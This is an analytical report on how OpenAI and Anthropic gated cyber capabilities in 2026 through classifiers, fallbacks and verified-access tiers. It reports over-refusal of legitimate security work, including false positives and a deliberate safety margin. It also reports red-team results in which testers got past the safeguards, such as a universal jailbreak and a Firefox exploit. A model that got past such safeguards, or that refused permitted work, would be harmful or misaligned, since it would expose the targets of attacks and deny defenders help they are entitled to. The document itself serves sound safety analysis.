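In response, OpenAI widened the live blocking so that users outside Trusted Access for Cyber could no longer use GPT-5.5 for large-scale vulnerability research by agents or to develop exploit chains. OpenAI acknowledged that both uses could help defenders. The table shows how its treatment of risky requests changed over eleven weeks.

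| Model | Main live response to high-risk cyber requests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Fallback to GPT-5.2, sometimes for the whole account |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Blocks for unverified customers with zero data retention; monitoring and later enforcement for others |
| GPT-5.5 | Blocks for users outside Trusted Access for Cyber |

Meanwhile, OpenAI was still training the model to refuse less, so it relied more on the monitor to restrict dual-use requests. This lets OpenAI relax the monitor for a verified penetration tester without training a second model, but it also makes the safeguard depend heavily on a classifier that testers had repeatedly beaten.

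OpenAI also made arrangements with API customers whose users do a lot of security work. Some of these customers let OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag as a severe cyber risk, and others share threat intelligence with the company.

The AI Security Institute also tested the new safeguards. According to OpenAI, the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got the model to help with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify that the final version worked because OpenAI had given it a wrongly configured one.

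On both occasions, a small expert team got past the safeguards within about a working day. The shorter time, six hours compared with ten for GPT-5.3-Codex, does not necessarily mean that the safeguards had become weaker, because the institute's testers had more experience by then and the two sets of requests may have differed.

OpenAI's other evidence is more favourable. In their final configuration, the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from OpenAI's external testing campaigns. This shows that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but it is much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop new attacks. The institute's unfinished retest would have helped most on that question.

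The company also asked a group of outside advisers, the Cyber Frontier Risk Council, where the blocks might obstruct defenders. The council recommended keeping much vulnerability research generally available if people did it on their own systems, open-source software or laboratory copies, and if the model produced only defensive results, such as a reproduced crash or a tested patch. A monitor can check what the model produces, but it is harder to tell from a conversation who owns a system.

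On 5 May, OpenAI extended the High cyber safeguards to a faster model, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first Instant model to receive them.

### Google, Anthropic and Claude Opus 4.7

By the time GPT-5.3-Codex appeared, Google had deployed probes in Gemini that drew on work by Kramár and colleagues. The published error rates come from research tests, so customers cannot use them to determine how often the deployed probes make mistakes. Meta and Microsoft had set cyber thresholds by January 2026, but a threshold only determines when a model needs safeguards and does not show which ones a particular model has.

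Anthropic's most visible change came in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk cyber work. The company already used cyber classifiers to detect abuse, and had improved them after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes Opus 4.7 as the first model on which Anthropic tested the new safeguards, before any broader release of models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Security professionals could apply for an exemption. The security blog jcmunera warned that Opus 4.7 might refuse requests that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had accepted.

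Testing the blocks on a weaker model first makes sense because an attacker who gets past them gains less. OpenAI had introduced its blocks on its most cyber-capable models, where a failure would do more harm.

Anthropic also tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training while preserving its other skills, which is rare for a widely released model. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to the jcmunera blog. The blog calls the gap intentional, but Mythos Preview is a stronger model generally, so the scores cannot show how much of the gap came from Anthropic's training changes. Opus 4.7 still scored higher than GPT-5.4, which got 66.3%, and remained very capable at this task.

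The reduction may also have been hard to maintain. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests when run without safeguards. If each new model gains cyber skill along with general coding skill, developers have to rely more on blocking to prevent misuse.

Users of Claude Code soon reported false positives. SC Media, citing The Register, reported more than 30 complaints in April that Anthropic's usage-policy classifier had blocked apparently harmless content. The complaints involved ordinary software development, prompts in Russian, structural biology and cybersecurity course materials. The classifier also enforces rules unrelated to cyber misuse, and complaints had been rising since October 2025, so Opus 4.7 cannot have caused all of them.

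Some customers complained that the system did not recognise their exemption when they used the model through the API, even though Anthropic had already approved their cyber work. A better classifier would not have helped them, because the error was in matching their requests to their approvals.

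## February to October 2026: wider access for verified defenders

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security workers, whose work its new monitors were most likely to flag wrongly. The programme loosens the cyber safeguards for these workers once OpenAI has checked who they are, an arrangement known as verified access. Anthropic reached a similar arrangement by withholding its strongest model from the public in April and then gradually giving more organisations access.

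### What an identity check adds

Verifying identity can help separate honest senders from intruders who send the same request, which a classifier that sees only the text cannot do. Suppose 100 people send the same request and ten are intruders. An identity check passes 72 of the 90 honest senders and one intruder. Intruders then make up about 1% of the 73 verified senders and a third of the 27 unverified ones. The provider can help verified senders fully and restrict everyone else.

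The 18 honest senders who did not pass are worse off than before, because they are now grouped with nearly all the intruders. Many objections to verified access concern people like them.

Verifying a user's identity also does not establish what she is authorized to do. A penetration tester's passport does not show that a hospital has hired her to test its network. OpenAI and Anthropic limit verified users to systems they own or have permission to test, but largely take users at their word. Still, the provider knows a verified user's name, so she risks more than losing her account if she attacks a system without permission.

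### Trusted Access for Cyber

According to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), individuals could verify themselves online with a photo of a government-issued identity document, which the company Persona processed. Businesses applied on behalf of whole teams through an OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) barred even verified users from using the models to steal data, make or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

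On 14 April, OpenAI added further tiers and released GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest of them. It was the first of OpenAI's Cyber models, which are versions of its general models trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives binary reverse engineering as an example of what the model could do. Malware analysts often need this technique to work out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* reported that a few hundred users would get it first. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had joined the wider programme, including Bank of America, Cisco, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American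 and British government institutes that test AI models.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using two requests. The first was for a program demonstrating a published flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. When an ordinary user made this request, OpenAI's system flagged it or the model offered a defensive alternative. GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and its documentation for a user with trusted access. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declined, even for a user with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and confirmed that it worked on a local test system.

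Nothing in that request showed that the user owned the website. OpenAI said its safeguards would keep blocking attempts to exploit other people's systems, but at this access level the company depends mostly on having vetted the customer properly and on noticing misuse afterwards. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

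In August 2026, OpenAI split the programme, which was by then part of a larger security offering called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and comes with the Cyber models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

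Blue removed OpenAI's system-level cyber blocks from GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model at the time, but left the refusals trained into the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
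| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI wrote this test and chose requests that Blue was not meant to cover, so the figures do not reflect a defender's ordinary work. They show that removing the blocks makes little difference when the model has also been trained to refuse. One of the requests that only GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled was for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies. An unvetted customer should not have such a tool, which is similar to what the password thief in OpenAI's 2025 report was building.

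GPT-5.6-Cyber is more permissive than GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

OpenAI released its newest Cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, and even Red customers need separate approval to use it. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On Astra, OpenAI's flagship, Blue users usually get the same safeguards as everyone else, unless their organisation also has approval for Red.

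### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It first gave the model to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. The partners included some of the world's largest technology companies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

OpenAI had released its strongest models to everyone and relied on monitors to restrict them. Anthropic did not think it could do this safely with Mythos Preview. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough not to block defenders. Anthropic had not built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. It expected rivals to have similarly capable models within six to 12 months, possibly without these safeguards, so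 partners had limited time to repair their software before attackers could use a comparable model.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose code many others depended on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week later it offered the partners Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the public model Claude Fable 5.

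This choice of partners is sensible if access has to be scarce, because one repair in widely used software protects many people. It does not directly help a town's water company that runs its own old software. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic had a separate scheme for ordinary security work, the Cyber Verification Program. Before October it had a single level, which Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes as free for users of Opus and Sonnet models whose legitimate work the safeguards interrupted. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the program would extend to Mythos models. In October, three tiers replaced the single level, according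 to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 |

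Every tier includes recent Mythos models, so an individual with a passport and a paid account can apply to use the successors to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release six months earlier. Safeguards on these models still limit offensive work. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access and need no new approval for the models they already use.

Anthropic forbids some acts at every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. It also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose, even from its most trusted customers. The company is still adjusting its classifiers, so they may block even approved users by mistake.

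Higher tiers require much more evidence from applicants. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must supply proof of its employer's security programme and of its own experience. It must also supply confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing company can rely on a professional accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Applicants for Specialized Access must also explain which tasks they cannot do in the Red Team tier.

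### How the two programmes differ

The table compares the rules in force in late 2026. Phishing-resistant sign-in uses credentials, such as a hardware key, that a fake website cannot capture and reuse.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Blue only | Defense Access only |
| Zero data retention | Needs separate approval | Only for organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models |
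| Sign-in for the lower tier | Individuals need a physical security key | Multi-factor authentication, which must be phishing-resistant from 15 December |
| Sign-in for higher tiers | Single sign-on for Red | Phishing-resistant sign-in on devices the organisation controls; Specialized Access adds single sign-on |
| US government's part in approvals | None stated | Joint review of every Specialized Access application |

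Both companies want to monitor verified users, which is reasonable when they have removed some of the live blocks. This revives the conflict with security firms that want zero data retention, and each company offers or plans a compromise. Anthropic intends to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage that the customers control. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through the API with zero retention generally need an additional arrangement, Private Safety Processing.

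The American government's role in access decisions is clearest at Anthropic. The company consulted the government before expanding Glasswing in June, and the government now helps review each Specialized Access application in depth. Anthropic sets no target time for these reviews. Officials could draw on intelligence about an applicant that a private company lacks, though neither Anthropic nor the government has published the criteria. OpenAI has consulted federal and state security officials about its approach but describes the decision to admit a customer as its own.

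### One bug hunter, two applications

An independent bug hunter, who reports flaws in companies' software for a reward, might find the server code with the unchecked input in a product whose maker invites outsiders to test it. She might then want a model's help to confirm that the flaw is real.

At OpenAI, an applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where Daybreak is available. Before proving their identity, they must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and codes sent by email or text. They register two secure ways to sign in, at least one of them a physical key that OpenAI accepts. A passkey stored on a phone does not count as the physical key. They then save their recovery keys, sign back in, complete the identity check and select the physical key they will use for Daybreak. If OpenAI admits them, they must still switch Daybreak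 on in Codex before making a request, because it is off by default.

The security rules that protect her account from thieves can also lock her out. OpenAI warns that a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account, and that support staff cannot bypass the protection.

She applies to Anthropic through an online portal and must have a paid plan. She needs a physical identity document, a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie, and a description of her work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If she has an individual plan, Defense Access is turned on automatically when she is approved. It covers bug bounty work she does on her own behalf, but work for a client needs separate approval. On the cheapest paid plan, she has to buy usage credits to use a Mythos model.

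Either programme should help her understand the flaw and draft a report. Anthropic's Defense Access explicitly includes checking that a vulnerability is real, and the React example suggests that OpenAI's lower tier can produce a demonstration for a test system. Only the higher tiers cover full exploits, and neither company opens those tiers to individual applicants. She gets no extra help on OpenAI's newest general models.

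She could form a company. OpenAI considers only approved businesses for Red, while Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name as evidence for Red Team Access. Without that or a comparable credential, the firm would need a business registration at least a year old and at least two certified testers, which rules out someone working alone. She would also have to attest to running background checks. Meeting these conditions would not guarantee approval.

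### Defenders admitted and flaws found

In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that by November the company said "thousands" of security professionals were taking part. Anthropic's June expansion brought Glasswing to about 200 organisations. These are round figures from the companies, which did not publish rejection rates with them, so it is impossible to tell how many honest applicants fail or how many impostors pass.

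The main claims about vulnerabilities also come from the companies.

| Claim | Who did the work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3,000 serious flaws, by April | Projects using Codex Security, OpenAI's code scanner | Fixed |
| More than 10,000 serious flaws, by early June | Glasswing partners | Found |
| Over 400 flaws in the core of an operating system, by August | OpenAI, with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Found, with disclosure and repair under way |
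| 948 flaws in the core of Linux, by November | OpenAI, with GPT-6 Cyber | Disputed |

Accounts differ on whether the Linux flaws have been patched. The Vanguard USA quotes one news outlet as reporting that the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, all since patched, and another as reporting that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues. A prepared patch doesn't protect users until the software's maintainers accept it and users install it. Anthropic says defenders are now slowed by checking, disclosing and patching flaws, and no longer by finding them.

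One finding that is easier to confirm is a serious flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI found it using GPT-5.6-Cyber, and Google fixed it under the number CVE-2026-15903. These results are good evidence that capable models help skilled defenders, but weak evidence for verified access itself, because OpenAI's own staff made several of the discoveries and the Glasswing partners were hand-picked. A fairer test would compare what newly verified users could do before and after approval, and count how many misused their access.

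### Who gets left out

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A bank with a government relations department can lobby more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly responded with credits and indirect access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. Both companies also let approved security firms use the models on behalf of others. Credits help organisations that cannot afford the models, but OpenAI does not promise model access to everyone who applies for credits.

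Foreign defenders may also lose access because of where they are. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. In the October version of its rules, Anthropic said it considered the laws an applicant operates under, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and took more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but a utility may lose access through no fault of its own. For Specialized Access, approval also depends partly on the American government, which Anthropic says it is working with to admit more organisations abroad.

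Some researchers object to the limits on users who have been granted access. The Vanguard USA reports that they told TechCrunch Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who run openly published models with the safeguards removed. Their argument is strongest where those models are nearly as capable as the restricted ones, because where they are much weaker, the restriction still denies attackers something useful.

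### Fakes, thieves and insiders

Attackers can get around identity checks by using someone else's identity or stealing an account that has already been verified. Hardware keys make account theft much harder. Anthropic also limits how long a stolen API key remains useful. It requires customers in the lowest tier to replace their keys at least every seven days until 15 December, when it stops allowing API keys in that tier. Under this rule, the extortionists who used one stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access within seven days, unless they could also steal the replacement key.

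Insiders are harder to stop because their identity and employer are genuine. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks, caps the number of users and admits only members of the team named in the application. OpenAI relies on monitoring, legal attestations and controls that let employers restrict access to particular staff. A dishonest tester could still attack a stranger's system during the working day, and the attack might look like another assignment to a monitor. Stored records would at least help investigators identify the tester.

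Stricter checks also block honest people. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user described passing verification, using Daybreak for a day and then losing access without explanation. In another, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user verified since April described having to change accounts to meet the new security rules and then failing the check. OpenAI has admitted that it removed access from some Blue accounts because of a technical error in its verification process, and has apologised. It asked those users to apply again but did not guarantee that it would readmit them. The same error may or may not have caused the problems described on the forum.

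### Companies that choose the defenders

Axios argues that selective access makes OpenAI and Anthropic a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because they help decide which firms can use the best tools. Both companies also sell the tools they restrict. A security vendor without access may be unable to match a competitor that has it.

OpenAI had addressed this concern in April, before the Axios article appeared, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks, and it says that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. So far it has only partly kept its promise on criteria and checks. Age, plan and hardware key are objective conditions, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves it a great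 deal of discretion. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic publishes more detailed lists of acceptable evidence but reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An independent appeal would address much of this concern at little risk, since a reviewer could examine a rejected application without granting access in the meantime.

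## June 2026: how Claude Fable 5 blocks cyber requests

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that block most offensive cyber work. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5 and at first offered it only to the defenders in Project Glasswing. Two months earlier, the company had kept Mythos Preview from the public because it had no safeguards it trusted for a general release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that in the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

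Anthropic had tried to train some of the cyber skill out of Opus 4.7, but it left the skill in Fable 5 and relied mainly on the classifiers to keep users from accessing it. The company's compliance framework, which has two tiers of cyber risk, did not clearly require this blocking. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new techniques. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but thought its test results were strong enough to justify blocking anyway.

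### From probe to fallback

Fable 5 uses the two-stage design that Anthropic had developed against chemical and biological weapons. A probe screens all traffic, and a trained classifier checks what the probe flags. To adapt this design to cyberattacks, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated systems built to find weaknesses. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because they make large-scale abuse possible.

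In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user sees a notice. The API instead blocks the request by default and returns a coded reason, according to the system card (Anthropic, 2026). Developers who want a fallback must write their own or switch on an automatic one. Without a fallback, their customers would receive plain refusals.

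A flagged request that falls back to Opus 4.8 is still subject to that model's own cyber safeguards. For legitimate offensive work, Anthropic recommended using Opus 4.8 with an exemption granted through the Cyber Verification Program.

Anthropic also began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including from business customers. Anthropic said it would use the records to find attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false positives. It also said it would not train models on the records and would log every time a person looked at them. The requirement ruled out zero data retention on these models, even for security firms.

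### Four categories of request

The classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories. Anthropic published the full list after it restored Fable 5 in July, ending a suspension that the US government had caused.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security products, copying stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
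| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, exploit development, moving between machines, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

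A request about the server code with the unchecked input could fall into any of the four categories. If a maintainer asks the model to fix a flaw she already knows about, the request is benign. If she asks the model to find the flaw, the request is low-risk dual use, provided that other models could find it too. Asking for a working exploit is high-risk, and asking for a worm that uses the exploit to spread is prohibited.

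Anthropic judges that prohibited requests help attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use a few of the techniques, such as evading security products to test them, but it blocks these techniques because they are so common in real attacks. Many security professionals also routinely do high-risk work, but a classifier cannot identify which users have permission to do it. Anthropic therefore planned to block all high-risk work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to restrict access to people it knew to be trustworthy.

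Anthropic's approach to vulnerabilities is more unusual, because it tries to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If several models can find a flaw, Fable 5's help adds little for attackers and lets the software's owner fix it. Anthropic is stricter about exploits because an attacker can sometimes build one from a published report or from the patch itself. In *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026), Gidi Cohen, head of the security company Bonfy.AI, noted that this leaves defenders little time, since a serious flaw found by the model takes about two weeks to patch on average, while Mythos Preview had built working exploits from a disclosed flaw in under a day.

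The rule on discovery makes sense but must be hard to apply. A maintainer's request to search server code reads the same whether the code contains an obvious flaw or one that only Fable 5 could find, and nobody knows which until the code has been searched. The classifier could run after Fable 5 answers, but it would then have to judge how difficult the flaw was to find. The boundary also moves whenever another developer releases a stronger model, because some flaws pass from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, and a classifier trained on the old boundary will be too strict.

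These classifiers do not cover every crime committed with computers. They cover a deceptive email that delivers malware, but not one used to persuade the victim to make a bank transfer. They also exclude theft from cryptocurrency wallets and software that solves CAPTCHAs, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some such activities.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and it includes much of the low-risk dual-use category. The classifiers allow a request only if it looks very clearly safe.

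Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and a developer without a safety margin would block requests scoring 0.5 or higher. A plain request for an exploit scores 0.9, so the system blocks it. A disguised version scores 0.3 and gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.2, the system blocks the disguised version, but it also blocks a maintainer's request to check her own code, which scores 0.25.

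The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any of Anthropic's earlier models. The company said it knew this would frustrate people, but accepted that so it could release the model's other abilities widely. In July it added a new classifier, which it said flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging.

A wide margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful to attackers. Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, it was probably harmless anyway. The number of reported jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how much dangerous help the model has given. The margin does much less against a strong jailbreak. If a disguise lowers the exploit's score to 0.05, where an ordinary coding question might score, any threshold low enough to block the exploit would also block too many harmless requests.

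### What users lose in the fallback

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards to measure the capabilities that the classifiers block. The table compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, the model that answers flagged requests.

| Test | What the score measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Share of the steps towards an exploit that the model completed | 78% | 40% |
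| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model gained at least the ability to write to memory it should not control | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

In the Firefox test, each model received 50 categories of crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in the browser, and had five attempts to turn each category into an exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of the 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely ran its own code. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a success is not a complete attack on a Firefox user. It also starts from known crashes, so it does not measure how well a model finds vulnerabilities.

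The fallback therefore removes much of the ability to write exploits but very little of the ability to reproduce known flaws. It seems to remove more than OpenAI's fallback to GPT-5.2 did in February.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested early versions of Mythos 5 on attacking a simulated company network from the inside. The model completed the attack in six of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview. It never completed a harder simulation with basic security measures, though it came within two steps of the end. It made little progress against a simulated industrial control system. None of the simulations had defenders who responded to the attack. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks once it was inside them.

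### Twenty-seven turns before the flag

ExploitBench also tested the safeguards. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 component. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns.

That is early in a 300-turn task, but an agent can do a lot in 27 turns. It could read the patch, explain which mistake the patch corrects, and perhaps trigger a crash. A developer investigating a bug in her own software does the same things, which may be why the classifiers took so long to react. Some flags also came later than the average, and Anthropic did not report how far the model had got when each one came.

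Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 does not get far with a cyber request before it is blocked. Anthropic ran cyber tests with the model set to block instead of falling back, and reported that it made no progress on them. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* gives the score as 0.0 on every test. But these tests give credit for results such as a reproduced crash or a working exploit, not for a good explanation. An explanation of why a patch matters may be enough for an expert to write the exploit, while an amateur needs the finished program. The blocks therefore probably protect better against amateurs, whom the model would otherwise help most.

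If Opus 4.8 receives the conversation so far after a flag, it can build on Fable 5's analysis. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers fired consistently in every test. But the system card gives no score for Fable 5 working until the flag and Opus 4.8 then finishing the task, which would have tested the conclusion directly. The conclusion may well be right, since Opus 4.8 is weakest at the last stage of exploitation, where a good start helps least.

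The three episodes without a flag matter more if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of escaping, 3 in 410, someone who repeated the task 100 times would have about an even chance of at least one run without a flag:

1 − (407/410)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.52

An unflagged run may still fail to produce an exploit, and 99 flags from one account should attract attention. The model also did not try to hide what it was doing in these episodes, whereas real attackers would.

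### Attempts to break the safeguards

Anthropic wrote a series of offensive tasks, including exploiting vulnerabilities, creating ransomware and taking over a target system, and had several groups try to get them past the safeguards. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. A success therefore does not show whether the attacker got more help than those older models could give.

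In the table, "Opus 4.8 variant" means Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to those on Fable 5. The AI Security Institute and the unnamed partner did open-ended testing instead of following Anthropic's task list.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 variant | About 100,000 attempts by 5 June | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on a single task |
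| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions; some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 variant | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
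| 10a Labs | Similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 variant | Not stated | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single-turn request answered |

The public bounty is weaker evidence than its 100,000 attempts suggest. Anthropic estimates that they took on the order of 1,000 hours, or an average of one every 36 seconds, so most can't have involved much thought. Participants had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks heavily, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. They were also attacking a different model with its own version of the probe. The two successes were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

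The private bounty had the right target but far fewer attempts. The programme was short, and Anthropic required participants to verify themselves. It was so difficult that the company continued it as paid hourly work to keep people interested.

The automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, could rewind and start again, as a real attacker might. This test gives the cleanest comparison between models because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each under its default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. However, Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on attacks from its internal automated systems, so they may have blocked this attacker more effectively than they would an unfamiliar one. Some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic does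 not think the remaining 5% points to a serious weakness.

I would put most weight on the AI Security Institute, whose testers were skilled and worked against the safeguards that Anthropic actually launched.

 

They got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities within a few hours, and took about two more days to extend this to some agentic work. Testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model. The institute cautioned that these were interim results, that it had needed to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, and that the times do not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models. The six hours it spent on GPT-5.5 therefore cannot be used to rank the two models. The institute's early success does show that the unnamed partner's perfect score is weak evidence of resistance to experts, since developers are most likely to have prepared for public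 jailbreaks.

The Firefox exploit from Trajectory Labs raises a different concern, because Firefox is where the unguarded model is furthest ahead of Opus 4.8. If the same jailbreak worked on Fable 5, it could give an attacker much more capability than it did on the model the testers used. It might not work, because Fable 5 has different probes, and Anthropic did not report testing it.

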